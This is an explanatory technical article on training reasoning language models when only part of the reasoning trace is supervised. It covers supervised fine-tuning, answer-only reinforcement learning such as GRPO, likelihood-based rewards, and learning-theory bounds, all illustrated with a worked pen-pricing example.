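# Training reasoning models when only part of the reasoning is supervised

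## What a reasoning trace contains and which parts can be supervised

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working before it answers. This working, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought, can range from a few lines of arithmetic to tens of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words). Developers improve a model's traces by training it further on problems whose answers they know. Some also supply a complete worked solution to every problem, while others supply only the answers and let the model work out the reasoning itself. Partial supervision falls between these two approaches, with a training signal that covers only some of the reasoning.

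A small problem is enough to show the parts. A shop sells pens in boxes of 12 at 2 dollars a pen and takes 25% off the bill. What do 3 boxes cost? A model might write this trace:

1. 3 boxes of 12 make 36 pens.
2. 36 pens at 2 dollars cost 72 dollars.
3. 25% of 72 is 18.
4. 72 minus 18 is 54.

It then gives its final answer, 54 dollars. Each line is a step, a unit that a reader can judge on its own.

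Now suppose that in the last two lines the model takes 25% of 72 to be 20, and then takes 72 minus 20 to be 54. Both steps are wrong, but the errors cancel and the final answer is still 54 dollars. An attempt that reaches the right answer after at least one wrong step is a false positive. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025), which trained models on artificial problems with known intermediate steps, reported separate accuracies for the answer, for the trace and for both at once. The faulty pen trace would count as correct on the first measure but not on the other two.

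Traces from current models are messier than a four-line trace. Guo, Yang and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek describe one such model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). Its template required a reasoning section and then an answer section, each between its own tags, but didn't otherwise constrain the content. Over training, the reasoning sections grew longer and came to include verification, reflection and alternative approaches. *Giving Credit Where It's Due* (2026) sorts such material into useful derivations, repeated checks and abandoned branches. On the pen problem, a model might finish and then check its answer another way, by multiplying the discounted price of 1.50 dollars a pen by 36 to get 54. That line is correct but adds nothing to the answer. Or the model might write "25% of 72 is 20" and then correct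 it, leaving a false line in the trace that the final argument doesn't depend on. Anyone supervising steps has to decide how to treat lines like these.

### Imitating a whole solution

The oldest way to use a worked solution is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to assign high probability to each token of a given text. The text here is a reference solution: a worked solution from a person or a stronger model. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Native Reasoning Models*, write the question as $x$ and string the reference trace and answer together as tokens $t_1, \dots, t_N$. In that notation the SFT loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

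$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(t_i \mid x, t_{<i})$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$, and $t_{<i}$ stands for the reference tokens before position $i$. A token to which the model already gives probability 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the sum. One at 0.01 adds about 4.6, so most of the pressure falls on tokens the model did not expect.

The sum runs over every token of the trace and the answer, so SFT on reference solutions is the standard form of full-trace supervision. It also trains the model to follow the reference's method even when others are just as good. For example, if the reference takes the discount off the total, training lowers the probability of starting with 1.50 dollars a pen.

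### Rewarding the answer

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) drops the reference trace. The model writes its own trace $z$ and answer $y$, and an automatic check compares $y$ with the known answer $y^\star$. The objective, which training raises, is the expected reward:

$$J_{\text{RLVR}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, z)}\big[\mathbf{1}\{y = y^\star\}\big]$$

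The bracket is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, so for a single question the expression is the probability that the model answers correctly. In *Reasoning Pattern Matters*, Pang, Cao and Luo (2025) compute the bracket with a short function that extracts the final answer from the model's text and tests whether it equals the stored one. They also subtract a penalty for drifting too far from a reference copy of the model. The reward depends on $z$ only through the answer it leads to.

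The check isn't differentiable, so training uses a policy gradient ("policy" is the reinforcement-learning word for the model as a chooser of next tokens). The model samples a complete attempt at the problem, called a rollout, and the check scores it. To reduce noise in the update, the training program subtracts a baseline, which is roughly the model's usual score on that question. The result is the advantage. A positive advantage makes each token of the rollout a little more probable in its context, a negative one makes each token less probable, and a larger advantage in either direction produces a larger change. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) derives this method step by step and shows that subtracting a baseline doesn't change the average direction of the update.

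Older methods trained a second network to estimate the baseline. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and later used for R1-Zero, samples a group of rollouts for the same question and uses their mean reward. It also divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$ and $G$ is the size of the group. For rewards of 0 and 1, *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) reduces the formula to $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ for a correct rollout and $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$ for a wrong one, where $p$ is the share of correct rollouts. If the model tries the pen problem eight times and gets it right twice, $p$ is 0.25, and the advantage is about +1.73 for each correct rollout and about −0.58 for each wrong one. (*SPPO* (2026) uses the sample standard deviation,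 which gives about +1.62 and −0.54.) If all eight rollouts are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question in that round.

GRPO gives every token of a rollout the same advantage. Mishra and colleagues state this as a theorem whose main condition is that reward arrives only at the end. The remaining reward is then the same at every position, and the group shares one baseline. *Hidden States Know Where Reasoning Diverges* (2026) points out that sound steps in a failed rollout therefore receive the same penalty as the mistake. False steps in a successful rollout likewise receive the same bonus as the sound ones.

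The eight pen rollouts show that GRPO can penalize a correct step and reward a false one. Suppose all eight open with the same two correct lines. The sound trace and the false positive reach the correct answer. Of the six that don't, four correctly compute the discount as 18 but get the subtraction wrong, and two forget the discount. Suppose also that the rollouts are equally long, since DeepSeekMath's objective averages over the tokens of each rollout. The net push on the opening lines is then zero, because two pushes of +1.73 cancel six of −0.58. The correct line "25% of 72 is 18" gets +1.73 once and −0.58 four times, for a net push of −0.58. The false line "25% of 72 is 20" gets +1.73. This group is contrived, and in another one the model might subtract 20 from 72, get 52, and lose the reward. But in either case, GRPO's push on a step depends on how often rollouts that contain it end in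 an accepted answer, and the step's truth matters only so far as it affects that.

DeepSeekMath also places the two methods in one formula. Each update is a sum over tokens with a coefficient on each. In SFT the tokens come from the dataset and the coefficient is always 1, whereas in GRPO they come from the model's own rollouts and the coefficient depends on the reward. Rejection sampling fine-tuning sits close to both, since it keeps the model's correct rollouts and imitates them as if they were references. On the pen problem it would imitate the false positive along with the sound trace. (A derivation that treats the trace as a hidden variable ties the two objectives together more tightly.)

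### Why anyone wants something in between

Written reasoning takes much more work to collect than answers do. Pang and colleagues built a dataset for deciding whether two figures in a company's annual reports refer to the same fact. They collected answers for 110,000 examples but written reasoning for only 10,000 of them, which took eight professional annotators, with two financial experts checking the result. Marking a model's own steps is no easier. Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, notes that it requires a human expert for every step of every attempt, or a formal verifier for each inference. Training on answers alone can still improve a model greatly. R1-Zero went from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students, with rewards only for correct answers and the required format. However, its traces were hard to read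 and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, and DeepSeek began work on its successor, R1, by collecting thousands of example traces. An early comparison on school word problems, *Solving Math Word Problems with Process-based and Outcome-based Feedback*, found that answer-only training gave similar rates of wrong answers to process-based training with less labelling, but warned that errors in the reasoning are hard to detect and matter in fields such as education. For example, an answer check accepts the pen trace, which reaches 54 despite saying that a quarter of 72 is 20, but a tutor that taught a pupil this would have failed.

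### What the signal covers, and how training uses it

Methods of partial supervision can be classified by which part of the reasoning the signal covers and what training does with that part.

Supervision can cover a prefix of the trace, such as the first two lines of the pen solution, scattered steps, such as the discount line alone, or only the answer. Coverage can also vary across the dataset, with complete solutions for some problems and only answers for the others. Training can use the covered part as a target to imitate, show it to the model as a hint, or use it to grade text that the model wrote itself. These uses produce quite different updates, even when the covered part is the same two lines of the pen solution.

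Imitation does not require a written trace. SFT on the answer alone trains the model to go straight from the question to 54. Like RLVR, this is answer-only supervision. *Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?* (2026) adds the intermediate values as targets for the model's hidden states, the internal numbers from which it computes the next token. During training, a small extra layer called the step predictor learns to predict 36, 72 and 18 from those states. The developers remove this layer after training.

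Some methods give the model a hint, let it write the rest of the solution, and train it on what it wrote. PrefixRL, the method of *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026), starts rollouts from the opening of an earlier correct solution but doesn't train the model to reproduce that opening, which the paper found unstable. *Agent-G²* (2026) does something similar for agents, models that act over many turns, using openings from expert demonstrations. Hint-guided Capability Expansion, from *Beacon* (2026), extracts the crucial steps of a verified expert solution and shows them only on problems that the model otherwise fails. For the training update, it replaces the hinted question with the original, so the model learns to produce the same text without the hint.

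A reasoning trace can be graded using a reference solution, a trained model or a known answer. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) splits a reference solution into steps, gives the model the problem and the steps so far, and scores its next step by similarity to the reference step. The model's private monologue before that step is not scored. Other methods use a process reward model, which is trained to score each step of a trace. DeepSeekMath used one with GRPO, normalising the step scores and setting each token's advantage to the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onward. According to *Know When to Stop* (2026), VPPO uses a process reward model to find the first wrong step in a failed rollout, then rewards the steps before it and penalises the rest. Wang and colleagues' Native Reasoning Training (NRT) rewards a trace according to how probable the known answer becomes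 after it, without checking the answer the model gives.

Emadi formally defines partial supervision for scattered labels, in which the learner sees the outcome and a validity label for every $k$-th step. With $k = 2$, only the third line of the four-line pen trace has a label, and that happens to be the line that miscalculates 25% of 72 as 20. For tasks where every step must be valid, he models success as the product of the step labels. This model doesn't cover the false positive, which has two invalid steps but an accepted answer.

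The word "outcome" can describe two kinds of learner, and a theorem about one need not hold for the other. In Emadi's outcome supervision, as in RLVR, the learner sees the whole trace and lacks only labels for its steps. The end-to-end learner of *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (2026) sees the final token but none of the steps before it. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) compares this to learning mathematics from a master's finished statements and proofs.

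The most familiar case is a dataset in which some problems come with worked solutions and others only with answers. Pang and colleagues describe the usual pipeline as SFT on a small set of worked solutions, followed by RLVR on a larger set of answers. *Learning Agentic Policy from Action Guidance* (2026) describes LUFFY as using complete expert solutions within reinforcement learning itself, with weights that keep the model from copying them too rigidly.

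| Method | What the signal covers | How training uses it |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on reference solutions | Every step and the answer | Target |
| SFT on answers | The answer | Target, with no trace |
| Step predictor | Intermediate values and the answer | Target for hidden states and answer |
| LUFFY | Complete expert solutions | Loosely weighted target within reinforcement learning |
| SFT, then RLVR | Full solutions for some problems, answers for the rest | Target, then grade |
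| PrefixRL | The opening of a solution | Hint; the answer grades the rest |
| Hint-guided Capability Expansion | Crucial steps of a solution | Hint, absent from the update |
| Supervised Reinforcement Learning | Each next step, but not the monologue | Grade by similarity |
| VPPO | Steps of a failed rollout, up to the first error | Grade by a process reward model |
| NRT | The answer | Grade by the answer's probability |
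| RLVR | The answer | Grade by a match |

Some methods fit more than one column. Supervised Reinforcement Learning grades the next step but also shows the model the earlier steps of the reference, so it is partly a hint method. *Agent-G²* lists other uses of demonstrations, including preference pairs, which train the model to favour one attempt over another. These pairs are somewhere between a target and a grade.

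## One objective behind supervised learning and answer-only reward

The SFT and RLVR updates both follow from one calculation, which treats the reasoning trace as a variable that the learner may or may not observe. Partial supervision falls between the two. The same calculation shows why answer-only training can strengthen flawed reasoning.

### Summing over the traces nobody wrote down

Write $p$ for the probabilities that the model assigns to text. The model can reach the known answer $y^\star$ through many different traces $z$, so the answer's total probability is a sum over all of them:

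$$p(y^\star \mid x) = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\, p(y^\star \mid x, z)$$

Statisticians call an unobserved quantity like $z$ a latent variable. Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, applied their standard method for such variables to reasoning traces: raise the logarithm of the sum. Its gradient takes three steps to find. The derivative of a logarithm puts $p(y^\star \mid x)$ in the denominator:

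$$\nabla \log p(y^\star \mid x) = \frac{1}{p(y^\star \mid x)} \sum_z \nabla p(z, y^\star \mid x)$$

Here $p(z, y^\star \mid x)$ is the product inside the first sum. Next, the gradient of any probability equals that probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so each term becomes $p(z, y^\star \mid x)\,\nabla \log p(z, y^\star \mid x)$. Finally, by Bayes' rule, $p(z, y^\star \mid x)$ divided by $p(y^\star \mid x)$ is $p(z \mid x, y^\star)$, the probability of the trace given that the answer came out right. The result is

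$$\nabla \log p(y^\star \mid x) = \sum_z p(z \mid x, y^\star)\, \nabla \log p(z, y^\star \mid x)$$

The last factor is the SFT update for the trace $z$ followed by the answer. So a learner that has only answers can do SFT on its own traces if it weights each trace by the share of the right answer's probability that the trace contributes. A trace gets a large weight if the model is likely to write it and the trace makes the right answer likely.

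Nobody can compute these weights exactly, because the sum covers every possible trace. *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023) describes training a sampler to draw traces from $p(z \mid x, y^\star)$, then fine-tuning the model on those traces. A simpler method works when the trace itself states the answer. In that case $p(y^\star \mid x, z)$ is either 0 or 1, so the weighted distribution is the model's own distribution with the failed traces removed. Rejection sampling fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate its own fresh correct rollouts, therefore estimates the gradient of the log-likelihood.

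### How much hard problems count

If exactly one string counts as a right answer, the RLVR objective for a question is $p(y^\star \mid x)$ itself, without the logarithm. Its gradient is

$$\nabla p(y^\star \mid x) = p(y^\star \mid x)\, \nabla \log p(y^\star \mid x)$$

For a single question, the gradients of the two objectives point in the same direction and differ only in size. The difference matters once a dataset mixes easy and hard questions. Suppose the model solves one question half the time and another once in a hundred attempts. Log-likelihood gives the two weighted averages equal weight, whereas expected accuracy multiplies them by 0.5 and 0.01, a ratio of 50 to 1. *RL2ML* (2026) states the same relation in terms of the gradient of $p$, which has weight 1 in ordinary reinforcement learning and $1/p$ in maximum likelihood. GRPO falls between the two on hard questions, with a ratio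 of about 10 to 1 in this example.

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested whether the weighting matters in practice. Its method, MaxRL, divides the summed gradient of the successful rollouts by the number of successes instead of the number of attempts. If one of eight rollouts succeeds, that rollout gets a weight of 1 rather than 1/8. If four succeed, each gets 1/4. A question with no successes still contributes nothing, so the method only approximates the log-likelihood. The approximation improves with more rollouts.

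The experiments trained Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems and tested each on four benchmarks. In seven of the eight cases, MaxRL beat both GRPO and the untrained base model on pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is right. GRPO's pass@k got worse at large $k$. However, the heavier weight on hard questions slowed MaxRL's early progress. When a much smaller model trained for 50 passes over GSM8K's school word problems, GRPO peaked after about 10 passes and MaxRL overtook it only at around 30.

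### Where the observed steps go

When the data contain a complete reference trace, there is nothing left to sum over. All the weight sits on that one trace, and the formula reduces to ordinary SFT. Partial supervision splits the trace into observed steps $o$ and hidden steps $h$, and the same derivation gives

$$\nabla \log p(o, y^\star \mid x) = \sum_h p(h \mid x, o, y^\star)\, \nabla \log p(o, h, y^\star \mid x)$$

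Every text in this average contains the observed steps, so the model is trained on them at full weight, as in SFT. For the hidden steps, it is trained on a mixture of its own continuations, weighted toward those that make the answer more likely.

Observed steps are easiest to use when they open the solution. If the first two lines of the pen solution are given, $\log p(o, y^\star \mid x)$ splits into $\log p(o \mid x)$, which is SFT on those lines, and $\log p(y^\star \mid x, o)$, which is answer-only training that starts from line three. PrefixRL starts rollouts from a given opening but doesn't imitate it, so it keeps only the second term, and it uses accuracy instead of its logarithm. Scattered steps are harder to use because the learner also needs the lines that lead up to them. If the data contain only the discount line, a model that writes from left to right can't simply fill in the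 earlier lines.

### Three traces for the pen problem

Suppose the model has only three traces for the pen problem, and each ends before the final subtraction. The sound trace calculates 25% of 72 as 18. The flawed trace calculates it as 20, but the model still answers 54 half the time after this trace. The wrong trace leaves out the discount.

| Trace | Probability of writing it | Chance of answering 54 | Product | Weight |
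|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| Flawed | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.44 |
| Wrong | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

The products add up to 0.34, the model's accuracy, and dividing each by 0.34 gives the weights. The flawed trace goes from a probability of 0.30 to a weight of 0.44, so training reinforces it. RLVR also reinforces it, because the flawed trace succeeds with probability 0.5, above the average of 0.34, so its expected advantage is positive.

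Later training reverses the flawed trace's early gain, because that trace gains probability only while its accuracy is above the model's average. Suppose the model fits the weights exactly in each round and each trace's chance of leading to the answer 54 stays fixed. The flawed trace's probability rises from 0.30 to 0.44 in the first round. The model's average accuracy is then about 0.70, higher than the flawed trace's, so the trace's probability falls to 0.32 and then 0.20, and the sound trace comes to dominate.

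Now let the flawed trace also reach 54 nine times in ten. The average can never rise above 0.9, so the flawed trace never falls below it. The two successful traces keep their original ratio of 2 to 3, and the model ends up writing the flawed one 60% of the time. Nothing in the answer check separates them. (A later section takes up the conditions under which the right steps do win.)

The assumption that each trace's chance of success stays fixed is also optimistic. The gradient has another term, $\nabla \log p(y^\star \mid x, z)$, which trains the model to write 54 after a trace that puts the discount at 20. This raises the flawed trace's success rate towards that of the sound one, so the later correction may never happen.

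### STaR and the problems it skipped

Zelikman and colleagues built a trainer of this kind in 2022. Their Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR) had a model write a trace for each question, kept the traces that led to the right answer and fine-tuned the model on them. If the model got a question wrong, STaR could show it the answer and ask for a trace that justified it. To limit right answers reached by bad reasoning, STaR used only the model's most likely trace.

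Phan and colleagues interpret STaR as an approximate way of raising expected accuracy, which gives hard questions little weight. Their alternative, TRICE, aims to raise the log-likelihood. It stores one successful trace per question, replaces it whenever a new attempt succeeds, and trains on the stored trace when an attempt fails, so a hard question keeps contributing to training once the model has solved it. They tested both methods on Google's PaLM 2-M by tuning a short sequence of input vectors while keeping the model's weights fixed. On the 27 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems, TRICE reached 72.8% accuracy and STaR 62.0%. STaR finished without a successful trace for about 8% of the training questions, compared with 1% for TRICE.

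On GSM8K, TRICE scored 74.7%, STaR scored 53.5%, and training on human-written solutions scored 58.6%. Plain rejection sampling with four attempts per question scored higher, at 77.9%, but converged more slowly. These scores measure only whether the final answers were correct. Phan and colleagues noticed that some traces reached right answers for wrong reasons, but they didn't formally evaluate the reasoning.

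One of their failed experiments was an early sign of later problems. They trained a second sampler to propose traces when given the correct answer. In some runs the traces shrank to nothing, and in others the sampler copied the model's usual reasoning, including its mistakes, and added the correct answer at the end.

### Rewarding the probability of the answer

STaR and RLVR both need to check the answer that the model gives. VeriFree, introduced in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2025), instead uses $p(y^\star \mid x, z)$ as the reward. This is the probability that the model assigns to the reference answer after a trace, and it can be computed in one pass through the network. When only one string is right, this reward has the same expected value as RLVR's and no more noise, because it doesn't depend on which answer the model happened to sample. On MMLU-Pro,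 a set of exam questions from many fields, VeriFree raised the score of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 33.3% to 46.9%, while training with a separate verifier model reached 47.0%. If "8/5" and "1.6" are both right, though, the reward counts only the form in the dataset.

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, start from the log-likelihood instead. A handful of samples can't give an unbiased estimate of the gradient of a logarithm of an average, so they swap the two operations and use Jensen's inequality:

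$$\log p(y^\star \mid x) \;\geq\; \sum_z p(z \mid x)\, \log p(y^\star \mid x, z)$$

The right-hand side is the expected value of a per-trace reward, $\log p(y^\star \mid x, z)$. The JEPO method maximizes this expected value instead of the true log-likelihood. The gap between the two can be large. In the pen example, the left side is −1.08 and the right side is −2.19, almost entirely because of the wrong trace. The logarithm also shrinks the difference between decent and good traces. The flawed trace gets 72% of the sound trace's advantage under this reward, but only 29% under VeriFree's.

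Zhou and colleagues also object that the gradient of the log-probability reward trains the model to produce the reference answer after every sampled trace, with equal weight. If a trace concludes that there are 7 apples and the answer is 6, the model still learns to write 6 after it. In the pen example, the wrong trace would account for half of this training, compared with 3% under the exact log-likelihood. JEPO's multi-sample version reduces the problem by averaging $p(y^\star \mid x, z)$ over several traces before taking the logarithm, and it approaches the exact objective as the number of traces grows.

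How token probabilities are combined starts to matter when answers are longer than a few tokens. Take a reference answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.99, 0.99 and 0.01. VeriFree's reward is their product, about 0.01. *RLPR* (2025) averages them, which gives 0.66 even though the model assigns almost no probability to the last token. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt et al., 2026) lists another variant, NOVER, which takes a geometric mean of per-token perplexities.

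NRT, the framework of Wang and colleagues, treats all such rewards as choices of an aggregation function and adds others, including the geometric mean of the token probabilities (0.21 in the example) and a weighted sum that gives more weight to tokens the model finds hard to predict without a trace. NRT also subtracts the reward of an empty trace and sets negative results to zero, so a trace gets a positive reward only if it scores higher than an empty one.

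### Short answers and long ones

Kwiatkowski and colleagues compared most of these rewards in the same set-up, using two instruction-tuned models with 3 billion parameters each, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5. Two of their datasets, MATH and DeepScaleR, have short mathematical answers that a program can check. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first when the model always picks the most likely next token for the answer (greedy decoding) and then when it samples from its probabilities. Each figure is the average of two runs.

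| Reward | Llama, MATH | Qwen, MATH | Llama, DeepScaleR | Qwen, DeepScaleR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match with the answer | 42.7 / 41.4 | 55.9 / 55.4 | 28.6 / 28.5 | 38.3 / 38.6 |
| Probability | 44.2 / 41.4 | 56.5 / 53.3 | 31.8 / 28.5 | 38.7 / 36.8 |
| Average token probability | 44.0 / 38.4 | 57.4 / 47.3 | 30.8 / 21.7 | 39.2 / 28.8 |
| Log-probability | 43.3 / 34.7 | 56.8 / 44.2 | 32.4 / 18.0 | 37.9 / 25.8 |
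| None (SFT on answers, no trace) | 14.4 / 10.0 | 18.3 / 12.0 | 9.9 / 5.1 | 11.5 / 6.5 |

With greedy decoding, the choice of reward makes little difference, and several of the differences are within the variation between runs. With sampling, the log-probability reward does much worse than the other rewards. Kwiatkowski and colleagues think this explains why Tang and colleagues reported weak results for it on MATH.

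The likely cause is how the logarithm treats small probabilities. Raising the right answer's probability from 0 to 0.01 barely increases the probability reward but greatly increases its logarithm. Models trained on log-probabilities therefore spread probability over plausible answers. This lowers their accuracy when they sample but gives them much better perplexity, a measure of how little probability the model gives the reference answer, with 1 as the minimum. For Qwen on MATH, perplexity was 1.6 with the log-probability reward, 5.9 with the probability reward and 8.3 with RLVR. JEPO's multi-sample reward, which could be run only with groups of four traces, beat the simple log-probability reward under sampling in all four cases, by 3.5 to 6 points.

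These results also bear on the apples objection, but only partly. Training the reference answer onto bad traces didn't lower greedy accuracy. The comparison measured answers and trace length but not whether the steps were true, so it doesn't establish whether the traces still supported the answers.

The other two datasets, NuminaProof (mathematical proofs) and Alpaca (general instructions), have long answers and no automatic check. For these, the measure is the perplexity of the reference answer, so lower is better. The figures are for Llama.

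| Reward | Proofs: perplexity | Proofs: trace tokens | Alpaca: perplexity | Alpaca: trace tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.62 | 474 | 3.85 | 134 |
| Probability | 3.62 | 470 | 4.84 | 59 |
| Average token probability | 3.05 | 9 | 2.59 | 9 |
| Log-probability | 3.04 | 9 | 2.56 | 14 |
| JEPO (multi-sample) | 3.04 | 34 | 2.57 | 15 |
| None (SFT on answers, no trace) | 3.04 | 5 | 2.56 | 5 |

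The probability reward fails because any long text has a very low probability as a whole. An answer of 200 tokens at 0.8 each has a probability of about $4 \times 10^{-20}$, and a slightly better trace changes that too little for the model to learn from. Models trained with the other rewards do learn, but only as much as with SFT, and they do so by almost eliminating the trace. The five tokens that remain under SFT are formatting. On the short-answer datasets, the log-probability reward also shortened traces at first, but they recovered as training went on. The match and probability rewards did not cause this initial shortening.

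Kwiatkowski and colleagues traced the start of the collapse to the untrained models, in which longer traces for the same question went with a lower log-probability of the reference answer. The reward therefore favoured shorter traces from the first update. The Jensen bound may add to the pressure to shorten traces, since it penalises a mixture of good and bad ones. If the model skipped the trace on the pen problem and gave 54 a probability of 0.15, the bound would improve from −2.19 to −1.90 while accuracy fell from 0.34 to 0.15.

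To fix this, they tried penalizing short traces or drift from the original model, which preserved the traces but made the reference answers less probable. Training the model beforehand to write a trace and then answer kept traces at 100 to 200 tokens, but the result still only matched SFT. Tang and colleagues, however, reported that JEPO eventually beat SFT on long answers, after training for about ten times as long with larger batches.

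Wang and colleagues found the same collapse with the average-token reward. They attribute it to easy tokens, which keep the average high even when the trace contributes little. Their own rewards, which the comparison by Kwiatkowski and colleagues doesn't include, kept traces long on 200,000 varied question-and-answer pairs. With the best of these rewards, an 8-billion-parameter Llama base model reached 76.0% on GSM8K, against 65.0% with the average-token reward and 29.0% with SFT on the same pairs. No variant was best on all three of their base models, and the scores for competing methods come from their own reimplementations. VeriFree did learn something from these data, beating SFT overall on two of the three models. This may be because Wang and colleagues trained with GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the rewards and so enlarges even tiny differences between them.

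## How much a learner gains from seeing the steps

The latent-variable calculation gives the right update when steps are missing, but it doesn't give the number of extra examples a learner needs to compensate. Learning theorists have studied that number in a simplified setting without rollouts or rewards, where a fixed, unknown rule generates $T$ tokens for each question and the learner sees either all of them or only the last.

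### One rule, applied many times

Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, define the model that most of this work builds on. A next-token generator $f$ takes any string of tokens and returns the next token. Starting from the question, each round applies $f$ to the string so far and appends the result. After $T$ rounds, the last token is the answer and the tokens generated before it are the trace. Every round uses the same $f$, just as a language model uses the same weights for every token.

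The learner is given a class of candidate rules that includes $f$, but not which one is $f$. Whether it trains on full traces or on answers alone, it is tested on predicting the last token for a new question.

For example, suppose the tokens are 0 and 1, and the next token depends only on the last three. The rule multiplies each of the three by a weight of −1, 0 or 1 and adds the results, then outputs 0 if the total is negative and 1 otherwise. There are 27 such rules. Suppose the true weights, from the oldest token to the newest, are −1, 1 and −1. For the question 110, the total is 0, so the rule outputs 1. The last three tokens are now 101, which total −2, so the rule outputs 0. Two more steps give 1 and 0. An answer-only learner sees the question 110 with the answer 0, which eliminates 19 of the 27 rules. A full-trace learner sees 1010, which eliminates 23. It also gets four labelled examples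 of a single step, whereas the answer-only learner has to work out the intermediate tokens each candidate rule would have produced.

Sample complexity is the number of examples a learner needs. The formal definition fixes an error rate $\varepsilon$ and a failure probability $\delta$. The sample complexity is then the smallest number of examples that gives some learner at least a $1-\delta$ chance of getting no more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of new questions wrong, whatever the true rule and the distribution of questions. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, for instance, the learner must have at least a 95% chance of reaching at least 99% accuracy. The definition ignores computing time.

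For rules that write a single bit, the sample complexity is proportional to

$$\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

where $d$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class is. It is the largest number of questions for which the rules in the class can produce every possible combination of answers.

### How the need for examples grows with the trace

*Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* starts from two bounds that Joshi and colleagues proved for classes of finite VC dimension. The number of examples needed grows at most logarithmically in $T$ when the learner sees full traces, and at most linearly when it sees only answers. For some classes, the growth with only answers is linear.

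The paper then shows that with full traces, the number of examples a learner needs has a bound that does not depend on $T$, so the same bound holds for traces of ten steps and of a thousand. With answers alone, the number needed can grow at any rate $r(T)$ between constant and linear, provided that $r$ never falls as $T$ grows and that $r(S + T) \le r(S) + r(T)$ for any two lengths $S$ and $T$. For example, some class needs examples in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$, and another in proportion to $\log T$. The paper also proves that no quantity like the VC dimension can both separate the classes with slower-than-linear growth from the rest and bound how fast they grow. The saving from full traces therefore has to be worked out for each kind of task.

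The first proof that $T$ doesn't matter gave a bound with an extra factor, the dual VC dimension, which can be exponentially larger than $d$. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser, 2026) removes this factor for binary tokens. The new bound matches the single-bit formula above, so learning to write a long trace takes no more examples, up to a constant, than learning to write one bit. The bound holds even when every token of the trace must be right.

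Their method trains several predictors on random resamples of the data and takes a majority vote on each token. With $T = 1{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$, it uses 16 predictors. Voting helps because a single predictor has to be right at every step, which is hard on a long trace, whereas the vote allows different predictors to be wrong at different steps as long as most are right at each one. Altabaa and colleagues cite a proof by Li that a single predictor can need a factor of $\log T$ more examples, even when it reproduces every training trace perfectly. Ordinary SFT trains one model, so the result for voting doesn't apply to it directly. However, Altabaa and colleagues show how to distil the vote into a single predictor using extra unlabelled questions.

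### Guessing the missing traces

These bounds assume a deterministic rule, but language models sample their tokens. *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* therefore replaces the rule with fixed next-token probabilities. The learner estimates the probability that the final bit is 1, and its error is the KL divergence, the extra log-loss from using its estimate instead of the true probability.

The paper's central argument turns any full-trace learner into an answer-only learner:

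1. Take $n$ questions, where $n$ is the number that the full-trace learner needs. Each lacks a trace of $T$ bits, so there are $2^{nT}$ ways to fill in all the missing bits.
2. Run the full-trace learner on every one of them. One filling matches the real traces, so one of the resulting predictors is the one that the learner would have found with full supervision.
3. Use fresh questions with answers to combine the predictors into one that does almost as well as the best of them. (A variant simply picks the one that fits the fresh answers best.)

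The last step needs surprisingly few answers, because the number grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. The logarithm of $2^{nT}$ is proportional to $nT$, so about $nT/\varepsilon$ answers are enough. With the constants included, the bound is

$$m_{\text{answers}}(\varepsilon) \leq \frac{40\,T}{\varepsilon}\big(1 + m_{\text{traces}}(\varepsilon/24)\big)$$

for a success probability of two-thirds. Suppose the full-trace learner needs 100 examples, traces have 50 bits and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. The construction then uses about 830,000 fresh answers, which is a lot but not absurd. However, it also runs the full-trace learner about $10^{1505}$ times. The argument bounds the information that an answer-only learner lacks, but it gives no practical way to recover it.

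In the deterministic model, learning from answers alone takes at most about $T$ times as many examples as learning from full traces. Here the bound has an extra factor of $1/\varepsilon$, and the paper shows that this factor is unavoidable for some classes. One example is a table of hidden signs with $T-1$ columns and one question for each cell. A full trace contains a strong clue about every sign in its question's row, while the answer contains only a faint clue about the sign in its own cell. A learner that sees only answers therefore needs about $T$ times as many questions to cover the table, and about $1/\varepsilon$ examples for each cell because the clue is faint.

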